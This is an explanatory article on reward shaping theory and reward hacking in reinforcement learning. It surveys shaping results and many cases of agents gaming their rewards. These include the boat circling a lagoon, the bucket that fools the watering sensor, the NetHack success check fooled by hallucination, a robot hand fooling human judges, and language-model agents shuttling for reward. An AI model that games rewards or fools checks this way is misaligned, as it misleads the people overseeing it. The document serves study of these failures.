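This lets a designer improve the guidance as the agent learns. But many algorithms, including DQN, store experience and train on it again later. If a program updates the potential of the state the agent reached in a stored step but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost.

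### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

If potential-based shaping leaves the goal alone, what does it change? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answered this for Q-learning. He compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives only the original rewards but starts with

$$Q'_0(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

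Suppose both take the same step from $s$ to $s'$ and receive the same original reward $r$. The second learner's correction to its estimate is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Taking $\Phi(s')$ out of the maximum leaves the shaping reward, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, plus the first learner's ordinary correction. Both estimates therefore move by the same amount and still differ by $\Phi(s)$ after any number of shared steps. Most rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between estimates in the same state, so under them the two learners behave identically.

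In the column, the best potential for cells 1, 2 and 3 is their true value: 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Wiewiora's result implies that a shaped learner whose estimates start at 0 behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates for both actions start at these values. Going down changes nothing, because the estimate for that move is already correct. With $\eta$ at 0.5, going up lowers the estimate for that move from 0.81 to 0.405 in cell 1, from 0.9 to about 0.81 in cell 2, and from 1 to about 0.91 in cell 3. After going up once from each cell, the learner prefers going down in all three, even if it has never reached the goal.

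Without shaping, none of the agent's estimates would change until it first succeeded. The potential supplies information that the agent would otherwise have to collect, and this information becomes less useful as the estimates improve. The potential only guides learning and leaves evaluation to the original reward.

An agent with a misleading potential may waste much of its training in the wrong part of the task. Wiewiora points out that learners whose estimates start too low can take exponentially long to find a goal, while in deterministic tasks optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time in the numbers of states and actions. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent with limited training will find it.

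Wiewiora therefore suggests dropping the shaping rewards in small tasks and using the potential to set the starting estimates in the table. This is harder with a neural network, whose starting estimates depend on thousands or millions of random weights, so shaping is still useful in practice there.

### The effect of adding a constant to the potential

Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether shaping works at all, even though it leaves the differences in potential between states unchanged.

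In the first experiment, a Q-learning agent received the ideal potential, $V^*$, on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Wiewiora's equivalence explains why. Estimates that start 1 too high fall whichever action the agent tries, so it has to try every action repeatedly. If they start 1 too low, the estimate for a bad action can rise after the agent tries it, and the agent then keeps repeating that action.

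The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the first update raises the action's estimated value, and less likely if the update lowers it. If all estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. For example, suppose the estimates start at 0 and every step gives a reward of −1. If shaping adds 0.1 for a move in the right direction, the shaped reward is still −0.9, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat that move.

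Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except those that end the attempt. This raises the shaped reward for every ordinary step by $b$. To match the starting estimates and the usual reward per step $r$, they set

$$b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

In the example, $b$ is 1. The move that earned −0.9 now earns 0.1, and a move the wrong way earns less than 0. The guarantee still holds because the final potential remains 0.

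On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when $b$ matched their starting estimates. When each step gave a reward of −1, results with the matching $b$ varied much more between runs. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the correction lowers all the other potentials by 20, so ending an attempt anywhere gives a reward of about 20. Some agents learned to head for a place where an earlier attempt had run out of time, and never learned the route to the goal.

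The constant also mattered for DQN. In Mountain Car, where each step gave a reward of −1, the researchers used the car's speed as the potential. This rewards the agent for building momentum even when the car is moving away from the flag, whereas a potential based on distance would discourage moving away. Agents solved the task reliably with $b$ at 0 or 1, did best at 1, and failed at the other values tested. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step, agents did better than without shaping at every value of $b$ that was 0 or below, but very poorly at every value above 0.

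These experiments used small tasks and five to ten training runs per setting. They still show that a proof about optimal policies is little help in predicting how fast an agent learns, since all these potentials are equally safe in theory but some ruined training.

### How much exploration shaping can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much experience a good hint can save. In their analysis the hint is a rough estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal value of each state. A factor $\beta$ measures its quality:

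$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

A perfect estimate has a $\beta$ of 1, and one that may be too low by half has a $\beta$ of 2.

They built the estimate into UCBVI, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. Their version shrinks the bonus in states with a low $\tilde V$ and caps the agent's own estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V$. It uses the same information as shaping but doesn't add $\tilde V$ to the reward, so the analysis doesn't directly measure the benefit of potential-based rewards.

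The cap lets the agent stop exploring parts of the task. Suppose the best action at a junction is worth 10 and another action leads to a state with a $\tilde V$ of 4 and no immediate reward. If $\beta$ is 2, that state can be worth at most 8, so the agent can soon stop going there. If $\beta$ is 3, the state could be worth as much as 12, so the agent has to explore further. Once the agent rules out an action, it can also ignore every state reachable only through ruled-out actions.

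The result is a bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses over $T$ attempts because it doesn't yet follow the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that grow much more slowly with $T$, the bound is proportional to

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{S_{\text{remain}}\,A\,T}$$

Here $H$ is the length of an attempt, $A$ is the number of actions, $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest estimate, and $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the number of states that the hint can't rule out. A better estimate lowers $\beta$ and usually $S_{\text{remain}}$.

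Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. An agent without a hint explores both halves, but an agent with a good estimate can ignore the half without the goal. This halves $S_{\text{remain}}$ and lowers this part of the bound by about 29 per cent. The agent then needs about half as many attempts to reach a given average regret per attempt.

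Their simulations support the idea that hints help most when there are useless states to ignore. In a double corridor, with the goal at one end and many useless states at the other, the new algorithm did far better than plain UCBVI. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where any exploration beyond the start leads towards the goal. Capping the estimates usually helped more than changing the bonus, and doing both worked best. Estimates with a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very poor estimates slowed learning, especially in corridors with only one or two paths to the goal.

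The researchers made these hints by randomly rescaling the true optimal values, but a designer who had those values wouldn't need to train an agent. The experiments show how much a hint of a given quality helps, but not how good a hint a person can write for an unfamiliar task.

### A test on a humanoid robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried potential-based shaping on a much larger problem in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run at a commanded speed and turn on command. The policy controlled ten leg joints 100 times a second, and they trained it with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots at once.

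The basic reward was for following commands, moving smoothly and not falling. The researchers added three shaping terms that rewarded the robot for keeping its body upright, keeping its body near a height of 0.60 metres, and keeping its legs symmetrical and straight. In one version, the robot earned these rewards at every time step for being in a good posture. In the other, it earned them only when its posture improved and lost them when it got worse. They trained each version ten times.

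With potential-based shaping, the agent scored slightly higher on the basic reward and reached that score marginally sooner. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

Potential-based shaping showed its larger advantage when the researchers multiplied the weight of a single shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10. Training changed little with the potential-based form, but with direct shaping at high weights, the robot earned less of the basic reward in order to collect more of the posture reward. A strong reward for staying upright was particularly harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways. An engineer would therefore need fewer attempts to find usable weights with potential-based shaping.

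In this benchmark, Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem by leaving the discount out of the shaping term, using $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, because training was unstable with it. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a potential of 1, the standard formula gives a robot that holds a perfect posture −0.01 at every step. Even an improvement earns a negative reward unless the potential rises by more than about 0.0101 in a single step of a hundredth of a second. Müller and Kudenko discuss the same problem and use exponentially growing potentials to reduce it.

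Without the discount, the strict guarantee no longer holds. In the column, with $\gamma$ still at 0.9 for the return, leaving it out would make looping between cells 2 and 3 better than entering the goal if cell 3's potential were above about 2.1. Nobody can compute the best policy for the humanoid, so the benchmark can't show whether anything similar happened there, but it does show that a close variant of the proven method was easier to tune than direct shaping.

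### Why many designers do without the guarantee

Gupta and colleagues say that people rarely use potential-based shaping in practice, and Jeon and colleagues say that most successful work in robotics uses direct rewards. But Parr said in a lecture that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper. None of them gives a count. If practitioners mostly avoid the method, it may be because the drawbacks of getting the guarantee outweigh its value to them.

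The clearest evidence of such a drawback comes from exploration bonuses in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Forbes and colleagues started with random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching states that a neural network can't yet predict well. The bonus helps agents find the game's rare rewards, but it can also distract them. Agents trained with it are known to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

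Several earlier methods convert such a bonus into a form that preserves the best policy. One of them subtracts all the bonuses on the last step of the attempt. Because of discounting, this final penalty has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels. It must be about 23,000 to cancel a discounted total of 1 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the attempt lasts 1,000 steps. In the experiment, the agent trained this way never scored a point. Another method fades the bonus out during training, and its agents got rapidly worse as the bonus approached 0. None of the earlier methods beat the plain bonus.

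Forbes and colleagues then tried a more selective correction. Their method estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus, and changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. A version that phased in this correction scored higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs each ($p = 0.038$). So the poor results came partly from how the earlier methods preserved the best policy, not from preserving it at all. But the new method's guarantee of preserving the best policy depends on accurate value estimates and on the learning algorithm settling on a stable policy, so it is weaker in practice than the 1999 theorem is when values are stored in a simple table.

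The stronger reason to do without the guarantee is that a designer may want to change the best policy. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that reward is badly designed. If a city rewards its traffic controller for average speed, and the best policy under that reward is to keep cars waiting on the slip road, a potential function can help the controller learn that policy sooner.

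The humanoid shows that a hint can be hard to tell from a goal. When trained on the basic reward alone, it often ran with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falling early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait, even though only direct shaping is meant to change the goal. Learners seldom reach the exact optimum, so a hint can also affect which good policy they learn.

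The robot kept closer to the height of 0.60 metres with direct shaping, averaging 0.596 metres, than with the potential-based version, which averaged 0.639. If the robot has to fit under something, the direct reward is the right choice and the height belongs in the definition of the task. If the engineer chose 0.60 metres only to help the robot learn to stand, the potential-based version is better because it lets the robot run at whatever height works best.

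## Classic cases of agents following the letter of the reward

CoastRunners is a computer game in which speedboats race around a course. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the score of a boat-racing game, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after each hit. It drove in a large circle, reaching each target just as it came back. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

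### Bonuses that never run out

The boat exploited the same kind of fault as the bicycle that rode in circles, since both gained reward by making round trips. If each target stayed down after the first hit, circling would earn nothing. But an agent that had hit every target would still have no reason to cross the finishing line, so the designer would also need to reward finishing. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases from AI research, suggests that the course also played a part, and that the agent would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon.

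*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a small looped track. The agent earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 per step. Every second tile has an arrow, so an agent driving laps gains a net 1 every two steps. An agent stepping back and forth on one arrow tile gains the same amount, so both policies earn about 50 over an attempt of 100 steps.

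The researchers also measured performance as clockwise minus anticlockwise movement, but the agent never received this measure. Two standard agents, one based on Q-learning and one on policy gradients, both learned to shuttle back and forth. Laps earned no more reward than shuttling, which requires learning only two moves. A matching loss of 3 for backing off an arrow tile would make shuttling unprofitable, as in the bicycle example.

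Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models and a limit of 50 steps. After training with GRPO, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a reward of about 22, but their hidden performance was close to 0. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because the models never tried driving laps. But a much larger model that drove laps without any training on the task earned only 24, so the trained models would have gained little reward by switching to laps even if they had discovered them.

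They also report reward hacking by GPT-5-mini, which they had not trained on the task. It shuttled between two cells. This case is weaker because the model may simply have played badly. It earned a reward of only 9.4, well below the 24 for driving laps, and its prompt described neither the goal nor the rewards.

Agents can get stuck in similar loops in Atari games, where engineers usually use the game's score as the reward. Suppose a prize worth 1 point reappears every 10 steps, while clearing a level takes 500 steps and earns 100 points. Clearing levels earns twice as many points per step. But with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the discounted return is about 9.5 for collecting the prize forever and only 0.66 for clearing level after level. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the returns are about 99 and 154, so clearing levels is the better policy. The score is a good measure in this example, and the designer can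 remove the incentive to loop by raising $\gamma$.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, based on the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of agents fights an enemy army, with each agent controlling one unit. The designers wanted the agents to win battles but rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's three races, the Protoss, has shields that regenerate. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the agents learned to let these shields recover so they could damage them again, instead of finishing off the enemy. Subtracting reward whenever a shield regains points would remove the incentive to wait.

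Giving each bonus only once is harder when the program has to recognise what the agent has already collected. To encourage an agent learning to play Pokémon Red to explore the map, its designer rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had seen before. Instead, the agent stayed in the starting town near some animated flowers and water, where the animations and people walking about kept producing new screens. The designer fixed this by raising how different a screen had to be to count as new.

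### A measurement satisfied by another route

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks matched this goal but was too sparse for agents to learn the task from it alone.

The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the earlier stages, including one for grasping the brick. The program treated the brick as grasped when it was 3 centimetres above the table, because the researchers reasoned that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But while developing the rewards, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the underside. The agent learned to turn the brick upside down, which raised its underside, instead of picking it up.

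Measuring height at the centre of the brick would remove most of the gain from flipping it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the top brick must be the right way up and its underside must line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions and leave an easier way to satisfy the rest.

Another agent in the same project picked up the brick but would not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, stacked bricks earn 1 per step, and putting the brick in place takes 10 steps that earn nothing. The agent forgoes 2.5 in reward while placing the brick, but recovers this within four steps of stacking it. Stacking early in the episode is therefore the better policy, but an agent that tries to stack the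 brick and fails only loses reward.

This agent had the same problem as the car that had to back away from the flag. Popov and colleagues got agents to complete the task by adding a reward that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the stack. They also tried starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper, which makes success easier to find without changing the reward.

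### Bugs and missing rules in the simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to build shelters.

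Some hiders instead picked up a box as a shield and kept running. This kept them out of sight, as the reward required, but the researchers had wanted the contest to stay inside the play area. They added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider that went too far then earned −9 for that step even if it stayed hidden, worse than the −1 for being seen inside the square.

After 380 million games, the seekers found a flaw in the simulated physics that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. A seeker could climb onto a box, grip it and push, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Allowing agents to push only when standing on the floor would have prevented this "box surfing". The researchers left the flaw in, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building a shelter.

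In early experiments that rewarded StarCraft agents for winning, their rewards rose as expected. But when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run to the edge of the map, outside the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

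*AI Finds A Way* attributes shield farming to a flawed reward and running off the map to a flaw in the environment. This distinction helps the designer decide which of the two to fix. A reward for winning is hard to improve, while a reward for damage would still favour shield farming even if the simulator had no bugs.

But the category can depend on which fix the designer chooses. In hide-and-seek, the researchers could use either a wall or a penalty to stop agents from leaving the map. According to the collection, if they had used a penalty, running off the map would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

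### Fooled sensors and judges

In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns a reward for each plant that looks watered, while the hidden performance measure counts the plants that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent steps into this cell, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered.

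Both agents learned to use the bucket. An agent that stayed there for a full 100-step attempt would receive the maximum reward throughout, but only about 5 per cent of the plants that were wet at the start would still be wet at the end. Removing the bucket would solve the problem in the gridworld. A more general remedy is to take the measurement from a sensor the agent cannot affect, or to compare several sources of information about the same plants.

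A program that checks for success can be wrong in a similar way. NetHack is a dungeon game, and one training task is to find a character called the Oracle, who is between the fourth and ninth levels. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2024 experiment in which an agent appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of attempts, far better than earlier agents, but had never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success.

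The program checked only which symbol appeared next to the agent. Checking the character's real identity in the game's memory would have prevented this exploit. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding it, so the lack of earlier exploits was not evidence that the check was reliable.

Human judges can be fooled too. Christiano and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which one was closer to the goal, rather than writing a formula for success. The agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the judges rewarded this because it looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

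OpenAI had suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling. That is plausible, because anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. But human feedback can replace a faulty formula only when people can observe what they care about, and it was much harder to see from a single camera whether the hand was touching the object.

### Clever solutions and hacks

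In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and people who study the game now consider the idea reasonable.

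Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped brick on a single spectrum of solutions that earn reward in ways the designers did not foresee. They argue that whether such a solution is welcome depends on whether the specification is right, and that there is no objective way to tell welcome solutions from unwelcome ones. A researcher who only wants to compare learning algorithms might count the flipped brick as a success.

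This seems right for some cases. Circling the lagoon is not inherently worse than racing, and if the designers had wanted an agent that hits targets, it would have been excellent play. Box surfing is harder to classify, even when the designers' aims are known. Baker and colleagues list it both among six strategies that demonstrate the agents' growing skill and as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment.

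In other cases, telling intended from unintended behaviour depends partly on facts about the world. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket is not a device like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The designer's intention explains why wet plants matter, but an agent with a moisture sensor could learn whether the plants are wet, and so distinguish a bucket from a sprinkler, without knowing anything more about what the designer wants. The boat agent could not learn from any extra sensor that it was supposed to race.

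The comparison with Go also depends on how easy the goal of Go is to state. The designers wanted the agent to win, so a strange move that wins needs no defence. Most practical tasks have conditions that nobody thinks to write down. When researchers trained an agent to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, it kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. Like move 37, this was a real discovery, but the reward did not account for the strain on the machine. The physicists were amazed that it worked, but asked the team not to do it again because it could damage the reactor. The team removed those coils from the agent's controls and retrained it.

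### What collections of cases can show

Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. *AI Finds A Way* tells 26 stories in more detail, including 16 that researchers recounted for the collection. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. If the account gives the reward, the behaviour and the effect of a fix, it can also show how the failure happened. The Pokémon case is particularly convincing about the cause, because the agent began to explore the rest of the map once its designer raised the novelty threshold.

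Such cases can't show how often the failure happens, because people record striking failures and rarely write about agents that learned the intended task from an ordinary reward. Nobody has counted the total number of training runs, so the failure rate is unknown. OpenAI describes it as "quite often the case" that agents exploit an environment in unintended ways, which is useful evidence from people who build environments but doesn't establish a rate.

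Retelling can also make a behaviour look more common than it was. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the runaway hiders would always win. A 2019 summary of OpenAI's findings by the technology news site Packt Hub says that hiders learned to run away only "in rare cases". Both could be true, since a strategy that always wins can still be rare in training, but a reader who saw only the first account might think that hiders usually ran away.

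In the flipped-brick case, the faulty reward was for grasping, an intermediate step, though popular accounts often leave this out. The detail matters because the researchers already had a faithful reward for stacking and introduced the error when they tried to make the task easier to learn.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the tasks before they see the results. In the gridworlds, both agents exploited the reward in the boat race and the tomato garden. But Leike and colleagues had built the loopholes into those tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how common loopholes are elsewhere. They also note that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that an agent is free of it.

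Collections of striking cases leave out negative results, which any estimate of how often agents exploit their rewards would have to include. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another.

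## Why pursuing a proxy can lower the true reward

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 to split between two things that its designer values equally. It spends $a$ on one and $b$ on the other. The true reward is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$, so each extra unit spent on either thing adds less than the last. The proxy is $\sqrt a$ alone. The agent starts with $a$ at 20 and raises it step by step.

| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
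|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both rewards rise until the budget is evenly split. Moving one unit from $b$ to $a$ adds about $1/(2\sqrt a)$ to the true reward and subtracts about $1/(2\sqrt b)$, so the move raises the true reward while $a$ is smaller than $b$. The proxy includes only the gain, so the move raises it at every split. By $a = 80$, the proxy reward has doubled, but the true reward has fallen back to its starting value.

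A designer who measured both rewards up to the even split would find that they ranked every split in the same order. The designer could not tell from this whether later steps would also raise the true reward, because it rose at first only because the agent started with too little allocated to $a$. If the agent had started at $a = 60$, the true reward would have fallen from the first step.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, whose results reflect what students know until the students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. Unlike a cheating student, the agent with the budget only neglects what the proxy leaves out.

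### Rewards that leave something out

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that does not specify when it applies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model with five premises to work out when a proxy that neglects part of the true reward does harm.

| Premise | In the budget example |
|---|---|
| The designer values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better | The true reward rises with both $a$ and $b$ |
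| The attributes compete for limited resources | $a$ and $b$ can total at most 100 |
| Each attribute has a lowest possible level | Neither can go below 0 |
| The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one | The proxy is $\sqrt a$ |
| The agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible | $a$ reaches 100 |

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in one state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could raise its proxy score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources on one the proxy includes, so it would not have settled.

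The second theorem gives conditions under which the true reward eventually falls below any chosen level. One condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other, compactness, means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or has a true reward below the chosen level. Given some technical assumptions, compactness holds if there are diminishing returns, meaning that as an attribute grows, the true reward gained per unit of resources never rises and tends towards 0.

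In the budget example, $b$ can't go below 0, so the true reward can't fall below 10. If the agent could keep lowering $b$ past 0, and each further unit did more harm, the loss would have no limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these attributes can total at most 100. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. A system that started with 2, 2, 6 and 7 would see its true reward fall from 17 to about 14.1. The loss is limited here too, because the limit applies to squares, so pushing an attribute below 0 would use up resources.

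In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the lowest levels are low enough. It is too strong because it rules out any true reward that has a floor, even though optimisation can lower such a reward too. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

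The budget example meets this condition when the agent starts at $a = 20$, because the true reward is at most 10 when $b$ is 0. But if the agent starts with 20 spent on each and 60 unspent, the true reward is 8.9, and pursuing the proxy to the end raises it to 10, even though the proxy ignores $b$. An incomplete proxy is therefore more dangerous when the true reward is already fairly high. Like the theorem it replaces, Neth's condition covers only the end result of optimisation, not how soon the loss begins.

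If the agent with the unspent money had to keep $b$ at 20, it could raise $a$ to 80, and the true reward would reach 13.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents this kind of loss. They also prove that a designer who keeps replacing the proxy can reach the best possible state. Each new proxy must cover the attributes where extra resources would currently raise the true reward most and least, while the agent holds the others fixed. Neth objects that a designer who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy, and suggests stopping when the true reward starts to fall, which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

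*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" starts from the fact that a reward reduces many qualities of an answer to one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then get the same score, and strong optimisation pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of such compression, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support, since a proxy that omitted half of what mattered still helped the agent with unspent money.

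### Why almost every proxy misranks some policies

A proxy can also go wrong without leaving anything out. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Equivalent reward functions are unhackable because they rank all policies in the same order, so the proxy has no fault to exploit. A pair is also unhackable if one of the functions is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, so an agent can't learn anything from it. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability.

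The reason is that return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Let the visit count $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

In the column of cells, an agent that walks straight down from cell 1 has a visit count of 0.81 for the last move. That move earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the return is 0.81.

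Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space because their probabilities can change by any small amount, so a small enough step from inside the region always reaches another possible policy. The two reward functions rank the policies at the start and end of that step in opposite orders.

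The cleaning robot's owner valued three rooms equally, but the robot's reward was 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy never reverses the true order of two fixed cleaning plans, but it can do so when the plans involve randomness. For example, one robot might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time. The second robot has a higher proxy reward (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

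Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still contain small solid regions. The result is weaker for a finite set of policies. These are separate points, so the designer can turn the proxy's direction until two policies tie without reversing the order of any pair.

Skalse and colleagues stated that this works for any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can agree with the true reward, reverse it or rank the two equally, and a proxy that ranks them equally is trivial.

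The theorem proves that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it. If the robot earned 1.001 for the kitchen and 1 for each other room, the two rewards would be hackable, but the proxy's best policy could never lose the owner more than 0.001 of true reward. The definition also counts harmless misrankings. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training is very unlikely to lead there. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem alone therefore doesn't justify their warning that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized".

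*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines when training moves from a better policy to a worse one. In its idealised model, training never lowers the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose correct answers rise from 30 to 40 per cent of all answers, while wrong answers that the verifier accepts rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The share of accepted answers that are wrong more than doubles, but the model is still improving because more of its answers are correct. If correct answers then fall to 35 per cent while the verifier accepts more answers overall, the earlier and later policies are a misranked pair, because the worse one earns the higher reward. Any such fall proves that the reward is hackable, even if the model later recovers.

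A designer may need a guarantee that compares only the policies before and after training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the starting policy.

### The angle between two rewards

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a nearly perfect proxy from a terrible one. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors, after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. The angle is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

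Suppose a robot divides its time between the kitchen, the attic and standing idle. An hour in the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and an hour in the attic 3, but the proxy swaps these values. The angle between the rewards is about 38 degrees. The robot starts by dividing its time equally, and training changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Kitchen | Attic | Idle | Proxy reward per hour | True reward per hour |
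|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End of training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first the robot can replace idle time with work in both rooms, which raises both rewards. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the attic to the kitchen, which lowers the true reward.

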